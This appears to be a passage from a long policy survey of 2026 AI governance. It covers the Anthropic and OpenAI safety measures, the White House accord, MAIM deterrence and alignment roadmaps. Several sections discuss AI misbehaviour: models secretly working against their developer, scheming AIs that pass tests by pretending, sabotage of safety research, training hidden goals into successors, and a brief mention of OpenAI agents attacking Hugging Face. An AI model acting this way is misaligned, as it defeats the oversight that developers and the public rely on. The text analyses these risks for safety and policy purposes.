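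In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company promised to revise the bill after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as a translation of older proposals. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this unconvincing and argued that a company shows what it would accept when it circulates a bill.

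### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Companies can act faster than Congress. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei announced several other measures, which he calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

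After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company has also delayed pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) of its next model from November until at least January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

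Lifland has estimated how much time such measures would gain, using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Proposed for law | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Voluntary at Anthropic | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, for the same two milestones |
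| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Voluntary at Anthropic | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |

The estimates for the longer wait are generous because they assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, which is a lot to expect of an experiment.

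The figure for the pretraining delay looks surprisingly small, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Both descriptions can be right, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a six-week delay a real commercial risk even if it gains the world little time.

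Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced to, but he says that the arrangement only partly meets Altman's commitment.

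An evaluator with employee-like access could follow a concern wherever it led. OpenAI's assessors instead receive the materials that each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with researchers. The work is also limited in scope:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is sending a team of six for four months. The team will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
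- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run. It also plans a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
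- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the fourth assessor.

The rules on publication matter as much as access. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the team that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report the gap. If there are no records and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

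These restrictions have some justification, since OpenAI has trade secrets to protect and an engineer's remark might be wrong. The rule against removing findings merely because they are unfavourable is also a real protection. But the arrangement consists of separate investigations with agreed boundaries, and a company could keep its most worrying work outside those boundaries. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so the access may grow.

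### The White House accord

OpenAI said its agreements fulfilled a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's pledge. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

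The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

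The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could also hire an auditor without giving it employee-like access. None of the dated commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could meet them all without slowing down. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has considered making the framework binding.

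### Who should set the pace

The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks the people now proposing restraint are the wrong people to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. (OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work.) Karpf says each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way.

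Karpf is especially critical of the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and they are backed by the threat of huge fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have neither advantage. Pay is also a problem, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the company matches those salaries, they will depend on it for their income. Karpf is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

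Amodei replies that he wants a law. His first essay already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. This answers much of Karpf's criticism, because evaluators with legal powers would be far more like bank supervisors. It doesn't solve the problem of who pays the evaluators, although the government could pay them from a levy on the companies. Until Congress acts, Karpf's description fits the voluntary arrangements fairly well. For example, OpenAI has control over what Apollo can publish.

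Others worry about competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few firms write the rules under an antitrust waiver (an exemption from competition law). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. The largest companies could choose standards that they already meet and smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei's proposal reduces this danger by exempting companies well behind the frontier, but a company that is catching up would eventually have to follow rules it had no part in writing. Congress could limit the damage by allowing agreements only on safety and pace and requiring a public agency to approve them. Each company could adopt embedded evaluators and waiting periods on its own without a waiver.

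The political theorist Hélène Landemore would involve the public directly, through a citizens' assembly in which people chosen by lot hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members would have no company to protect, and Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how people use AI. But an assembly takes months to organise and reach a conclusion, so it could not easily rule on each new model. It would be better at deciding how much risk the public should accept, a question about values that technical experts have no special authority to answer.

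### Racing in order to lead on safety

Mowshowitz mainly objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". The company builds frontier AI carefully, publishes its safety methods, and uses its success to push others to copy them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the companies almost always take more interest in those practices.

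The strategy works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards both better safety and superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's claim that the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that isn't leading.

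Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites Anthropic's statement that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that is missing. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one for staying in front. A company in close second place could still publish its methods, attract careful researchers and lobby for laws, while putting less pressure on everyone else to hurry.

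Lifland argues that even a successful national slowdown might be too short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks getting them that low would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then seek a deal along the lines of Plan A or Plan S, with Plan B as the fallback.

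Amodei believes that the United States has time for reasonable precautions and that stricter export controls on chips would hold China back. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment. Slowing down in the United States would be enough only if export controls lengthened the lead or China also slowed down, as Kokotajlo expects.

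## The case for national advantage and deterrence

Amodei's plan depends partly on America's lead over China. Some people would make that lead the first priority, so that a democratic state reaches advanced AI before an authoritarian one and uses the time it gains to work on safety. Others expect any bid for dominance to provoke the countries it threatens, and want each state to be ready to sabotage a project that gets too far ahead. Both groups believe that superintelligence could determine which states keep their independence, and neither wants to rely on a rival's promises.

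### Leading first and slowing down later

Racing to win has official support in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a more recent statement by President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

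Two of these critics had already set out the reasoning behind such calls. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, it rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. An authoritarian winner could abolish free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent.
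4. Some other state is racing already or soon will be.

If all four hold, a democracy that holds back only leaves the advantage to somebody else.

A lead could also help with safety, because a developer a year ahead of its nearest rival can stop to investigate a worrying test result, which it could hardly do if it were only a week ahead. A national project might lengthen that lead by pooling several companies' chips and researchers and guarding their models with military-grade security. It would also end the race among American companies, so the government could slow the whole effort with one decision. Supporters can also argue, as Amodei does, that researchers learn little from weak systems, so waiting is less useful than it seems.

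This is a serious argument, but a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it up by slowing down. Scher and colleagues estimated a lead of about six months. Once a national project had used up that time, it would have to decide whether to start racing again. The project would also put the technology under one government's control, which Kokotajlo and Ball fear.

### What winning is worth and what a race costs

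Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain as much as the argument assumes. AI scoring 30 on an imaginary scale might let its owner dominate a country whose AI scores 15, but perhaps not one whose AI scores 29. The leader would need a large gap, and rivals could close it by sabotaging the leading project or stealing its model. On a common five-point security scale, level 5 means a company can withstand top-priority attacks by the best-equipped states. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture even if they are designed well.

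The obvious reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of weeks into a huge gap in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it also makes it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI, in which case no country holds the advantage. That risk lowers the expected benefit of seeking a lead, though a government that trusts its engineers to keep control might still think it worthwhile.

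A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of AI progress, developers replace each generation of models in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study that generation or use it in their own work. Evaluations also become less useful, because a developer that can't risk stopping gains little from learning that its model is dangerous. Even perfect alignment would leave other dangers, such as the misuse of an obedient AGI or a preventive war by a country that expects to lose the race. Addressing these dangers requires laws and diplomacy, which better AI does little to speed up.

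AI could also upset the nuclear balance by helping a country find its enemy's submarines and missile launchers or attack the systems that command them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out how slowly states can adapt. Construction of the first of America's Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. A rival with much faster science could find a weakness long before anyone could redesign the boats. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

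Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races gives others a reason to do the same, while one that holds back can still bargain with or threaten its rivals. They based their claim that no AGI race was under way on facts from 2025, such as modest government spending, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

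### *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known plan for preventing anyone from winning is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject a hands-off approach, and they doubt that a moratorium would hold without reliable verification. They also reject a national project that aims for a monopoly, because nobody could hide it and rivals would see it as a threat to their survival. Their own strategy has three parts:

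- **Deterrence.** Each leading state threatens to disable any rival project that could give its owner dominance.
- **Nonproliferation.** Governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other reckless groups. They track AI chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, perhaps by making chips report their location, while companies protect model weights from theft.
- **Competitiveness.** Each state stays strong without seeking a monopoly. For the United States, this includes making AI chips at home, building military drones and admitting more AI scientists as immigrants.

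The parts support each other. Threats between two governments do not stop a terrorist group from using a stolen model, and a country that has fallen far behind in AI has less to offer in a negotiation.

### How the threat works

The authors call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under this regime, rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Suppose that an American project is ahead and China wants to stop it:

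1. China watches American projects through espionage. It looks above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people.
2. It tells the United States which activities it would not tolerate and how it might respond.
3. If the project continues, China starts with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run. It can then move up to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or their power supply. The top of the ladder is a wider conflict that includes targets unrelated to AI.
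4. Each step gives the United States a chance to stop. If American leaders expect to lose the project anyway, they have a reason to negotiate and to accept inspections.

The United States makes the same threat to China, so both hold back.

The threat is credible only if a state has the means and the will to carry it out. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states have both. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. States have the will because a rival that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it could get everyone killed. The paper therefore regards sabotage as self-defence.

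### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and find that AI lacks or may lack most of them.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
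|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can disguise AI-enabled attacks |
| Ability to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack by advanced AI |
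| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild data centres |
| Control | Weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape its owner's control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Few governments have accepted the logic |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM works through early disruption rather than through retaliation, as MAD does. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state can disrupt a project without waiting for an attack, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. This reply deals with attribution and the need to survive a first strike, but not with the trigger, visibility or the effect of the response. A state that plans to act early has even more need to know when to act and whether its own attack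 will work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of acting, and *V* the value of winning. A strike breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so the value of winning has to reach

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

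With invented values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, and 910 if the chance is 10%. Well-protected weapons push the chance of success towards zero, so no realistic prize is large enough.

The paper's model of an AGI race has no equivalent of retaliation. A leader with aligned AGI dominates its rival completely. If the leader's AGI is misaligned, the rival suffers the disaster too, so it gains no safety by staying out of the race. MAIM is meant to supply the missing penalty before the leader has won.

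In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. He explains that peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

### Unclear lines and hidden projects

Fully automated AI research is the clearest red line in the plan, but it is hard to detect from outside. AI's share of the work has grown gradually. A country could approach full automation in steps so small that none seemed worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

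David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft treaty, adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this line comes dangerously late, because a recursion might finish before anyone could respond. Governments could move the line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible, but training a model to program better will probably improve it at AI research too, and even its developers can't predict by how much. He also finds the plan circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out their threats but need effective threats to get the inspections.

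Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. The example is only partly convincing, because blacking out a country is plainly hostile, while AI research looks like ordinary business until very late. A vague threat against AI research is therefore easier to ignore.

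Sabotage might also achieve less than the plan needs. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

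Better algorithms are a more lasting problem for deterrence because they could leave rivals with no large target to bomb. If required compute keeps falling threefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 of the same chips in five years, and spies could easily overlook a cluster that small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM hold for some years, until states have a more verifiable arrangement, so on their view its value depends on how states use that time.

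### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A government might see the danger and still not act. The 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney think those leaders might prefer to risk American domination. A racing state can also take some encouragement from history. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme.

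*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state threatened with an attack on its AI project might as well continue, because it loses the project whether it gives it up or is attacked. To make defiance worse than compliance, rivals would have to threaten things other than AI. Abecassis warns that this changes the policy from denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, to punishment, which hurts the country elsewhere and is much more likely to escalate.

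Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would apply mainly to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion. A state could avoid an attack by developing AI in other ways, so it would lose much less by complying than by defying its rivals. This is a good answer as long as the other methods are nearly as useful, but it weakens once most progress comes from automated research.

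False alarms are the gravest danger. If cyber defences improved until only missiles could stop a project, a country might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way. Mazarr and his colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that a race to superintelligence would create such fears anyway, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would make them less dangerous. That is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race, but it doesn't show that MAIM is safer than an agreement or simple restraint. A public doctrine of sabotage might also make attacks seem more acceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

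For a rough overall estimate, Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, multiplies three judgements:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

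Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives about 25%. The result would be 51% if each step had an 80% chance, and 12.5% if each had a 50% chance. The steps also affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. A chance of about 25% is high enough for governments to prepare for, but too low to rely on MAIM alone.

### Proposals for a steadier balance

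Abecassis would keep the threats but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. However, states would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. The result would resemble MIRI's treaty but rely more on threats. Plan A's "mutually assured compute destruction" also makes the threat easier to carry out, but does so by placing data centres within a rival's reach.

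Mazarr proposes removing the threats through a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure so well that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

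These proposals suit a world in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no country ever faces sudden defeat. Mazarr expects the main danger to be a growing series of separate incidents, including some in which AI causes harm on its own. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fits that forecast. But Amodei's account of faster progress since the summer of 2026 is a reason to doubt that the steps will stay small. Resilience would help in either case, while a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep if one country suddenly pulled ahead. Such a promise also wouldn't stop a careless developer from losing control of its own superintelligence.

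### What each version asks of governments

The three approaches lead to opposite advice about how well to protect AI projects. The table draws partly on Delaney's recommendations for people who prefer racing or MAIM.

| Policy | Lead first | MAIM | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Harden them and spread training across sites | Build them in remote places where rivals can attack them with little loss of life | Harden, conceal and disperse them |
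| Model weights | Protect them from every rival | Protect them from criminals and terrorists, but stop short of level 5 security | Greatly improve cybersecurity |
| Monitoring of rivals | Track how long the lead is | Look for signs of a recursion, first by spying and later through inspections | Track progress, accidents and misuse |
| Attacks on AI projects | Promise severe retaliation | Prepare limited attacks and agree on warnings | Promise not to strike first, but keep the ability to retaliate |

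A government can't follow all this advice at once. If American leaders buried their data centres and perfected their security, they would protect their lead but leave China with fewer options short of missiles. Leaving weights within reach of foreign spies is also risky, because a stolen model might end up with someone more dangerous than the original thief.

Export controls on chips fit the first approach most easily because they lengthen the leader's advantage, and they are also part of the nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. CAIS AF, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, has urged the United States to secure the chip supply chain. But a wider capability gap gives a rival more reason to resort to sabotage. Controls that keep chips from terrorists and smugglers avoid this problem, while controls meant to hold China back increase the fear that MAIM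 is supposed to manage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that shared dangers such as misuse could lead rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation, which would be easier if the rules did not target one of them.

Delaney also lists measures that make sense whether or not one favours MAIM. Governments could monitor domestic AI research more closely and fund research on verification, so that they have the option of enforcing a slowdown. They could also fund more alignment research, which would shorten any pause that proved necessary.

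## The case for safety work that does not depend on a political deal

Treaties, laws and threats all depend on what governments will do, which is hard to forecast. Some people conclude that most effort should go to work that helps in most futures, such as alignment research, outside testing of AI models and defences against pandemics. They may well favour a treaty too, but think the chance of one is too uncertain to plan around.

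### Todd's method and priorities

Todd looks for interventions that help, or at least do little harm, according to many views of AI. From these he picks the ones most neglected relative to how much good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. Publishing every model's weights fails the first step because it would eventually help people make biological weapons. A single national project also fails because it might give a few people too much power. Independent testing of new models passes easily, since supporters of a ban, a slowdown or an American lead all want to know what the models can do.

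The method gives him eleven priorities, which fall into groups according to what they protect against:

| Danger | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Speed up alignment and control research; agree on red lines and build an off switch; prepare for an international slowdown |
| Concentration of power | Test and track what AI can do; maintain a balance of power |
| Theft and misuse | Make AI companies more secure; defend against engineered pandemics |
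| Problems after AGI | Prepare for questions such as how to treat digital minds and govern space |
| All of these | Prepare to use AI for the other work; inform and train more people; improve the list |

Alignment research comes first because once AI starts to accelerate its own development, the existing systems will build and align their successors. People need good reasons to trust those systems before then. Todd also wants more work on AI control, meaning ways to notice and prevent harmful behaviour by a model that may be misaligned.

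Testing and compute tracking would make it harder for a company to begin recursive self-improvement in secret and get far ahead. Todd also wants developers to keep power from concentrating afterwards by building models that do not obey a single person and checking them for hidden loyalties. Countries such as Britain and Japan could learn enough about AI to check American models and press for safer ones. Todd also hopes for a "grand bargain" in which countries share the benefits of AI and agree not to rush ahead of one another.

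The pandemic work needs much less cooperation, because a country could do most of it alone. Laboratories would regularly sequence the genetic material in wastewater and flag anything that grew exponentially, even a virus nobody had seen before. Governments would then give essential workers protective equipment from large stockpiles, while ultraviolet lamps and filters cleaned the air in buildings. If these measures brought the average number of people each patient infects below one, the outbreak would shrink, and vaccines could stop it from returning. People would probably also catch fewer colds.

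People can prepare for an AI slowdown without a political deal, even though the slowdown itself would need one. Todd thinks an extra year would be most valuable when AI first becomes able to drive its own improvement. He thinks it would be better still to spread the burst of progress that follows over ten years, instead of the 3 to 12 months he considers possible by default. Working out how to verify a slowdown and building contacts with Chinese researchers have to happen before a frightening accident makes governments want a slowdown. If governments never want one, only the time and money spent preparing are lost.

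### What a responsible company would do

Much of the technical work has to happen inside AI companies or with their help. Greenblatt and Larsen describe how a company should go about it in an alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040* that they call a very rough draft. They assume Plan C, in which a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and will spend that lead on safety. The company goes through four phases:

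1. **Preparation.** It develops safety methods while its AI is too weak to pose an existential risk. This phase has already begun. It ends when AI speeds up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold.
2. **Mitigation.** Its AIs could now do serious harm if they were misaligned, but they are also much more useful. The company guards against sabotage and gets as much safety research out of them as it can.
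3. **Pause.** It stops increasing capabilities once its AIs are able to take over both AI development and safety research. It then uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do so.
4. **Handoff.** The AIs build and align their own successors and make the strategic decisions.

The pause comes late because more capable AIs can do more safety research each month. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect that controls can keep the risk fairly low until then. They would stop earlier if the controls were failing or the company had an unusually large lead. Stopping early would also have little downside if rivals were advancing mainly by stealing the company's models and methods, since they would then slow down too.

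AI will probably help safety research less than it helps research on capabilities, because it is harder to check whether an answer about safety is right. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that

speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research)<sup>0.6</sup>

When AI makes AI research 3 times as fast, it makes safety research only about 1.9 times as fast. When AI research is 15 times as fast, safety research is about 5.1 times as fast. This widening gap is part of the reason for pausing capabilities work.

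Greenblatt and Larsen think the greatest danger before the handoff is that a misaligned AI secretly trains its own goals into the next model. They rank sabotage of safety research second. They worry less about an AI escaping to the internet, because most of the compute useful to it is inside the leading company.

They would test for these dangers in three ways. Control evaluations check whether a model that tried to cause harm could get past the safeguards. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show which methods detect or prevent scheming, where an AI hides its aims and undermines the tests. Behavioural tests then check whether an AI is good enough at the work and follows instructions as intended. These come last because a scheming AI could pass them by pretending.

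Greenblatt and Larsen concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows this plan. They also expect real companies to do worse. Companies would probably go past the threshold instead of stopping there, then lose control gradually as people became too slow to follow the work.

Google DeepMind's published approach is less ambitious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues think such AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods that a company can quickly add to how it already trains models. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

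The defence against misalignment has two layers. The company first tries to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they cannot easily check themselves. In case that fails, it also treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. The company may have to avoid training the model against the monitor's warnings, since that could teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

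The roadmap contains most of the same tools but organises them around when to stop and whether to hand over control. Shah and colleagues say a company could adapt their approach to produce an AI that can do safety research, though they did not design it mainly for that. They rely on capabilities growing without large jumps, so that developers can find problems in each generation of models and fix them before the next. But they accept that automated research could bring new generations very quickly, leaving little time for fixes.

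Anthropic's alignment researchers described a similar correction process in 2025. They would audit a model several times during training. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If the model kept failing in the same ways, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looked so hard.

### Irving's case for neglected bets

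Geoffrey Irving thinks these plans could work, but he thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will. He worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In a June interview with Reed (2026) for 80,000 Hours, he said superintelligence might arrive within two or three years but could also take 10 to 20.

Irving describes the leading companies' plans as variations on the same mix of training a model to have a good character, using models to supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. Like MIRI, he objects that developers have tested their methods only on weaker models. He expects a "phase shift" when models surpass the people supervising them, and thinks nobody knows whether models will still behave well after it.

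Irving was wary because of an earlier DeepMind project, which trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horribly racist poems. Irving says he and Amodei had disagreed about this as early as 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to stay good as it grew.

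Irving is more hopeful about setting capable AIs against each other. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson waited as senators came and went until he had a majority in the room, then called the vote. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule. Similarly, one AI might expose another's deception to people who could not have found it alone. This will work only if training produces honest critics and the AIs do not collude.

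Irving co-founded the nonprofit Resolution to look for better arguments. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and pursues several lines of research because none is very likely to succeed alone. Its founders think most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental.

They also expect partial successes to complement each other. A theory of how neural networks learn might show when in training to intervene, while AI-assisted supervision would show which behaviour to encourage at that point. Failure could also be useful. If the researchers proved that a popular method must fail under certain conditions, companies could drop it, and governments would have a stronger reason to slow AI down. The founders stayed independent partly so that they could raise the alarm if they found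 only obstacles.

Irving wants political action as well as this research. He tells Reed that AI development should slow down now, and that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough. He also thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, where there are fewer people to do the same work.

### Defensive acceleration

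Besides research on AI itself, this approach includes trying to make society harder to damage, regardless of who builds the AI or what its goals are. Irving points out that any government can work on biological and cyber defences without waiting for others.

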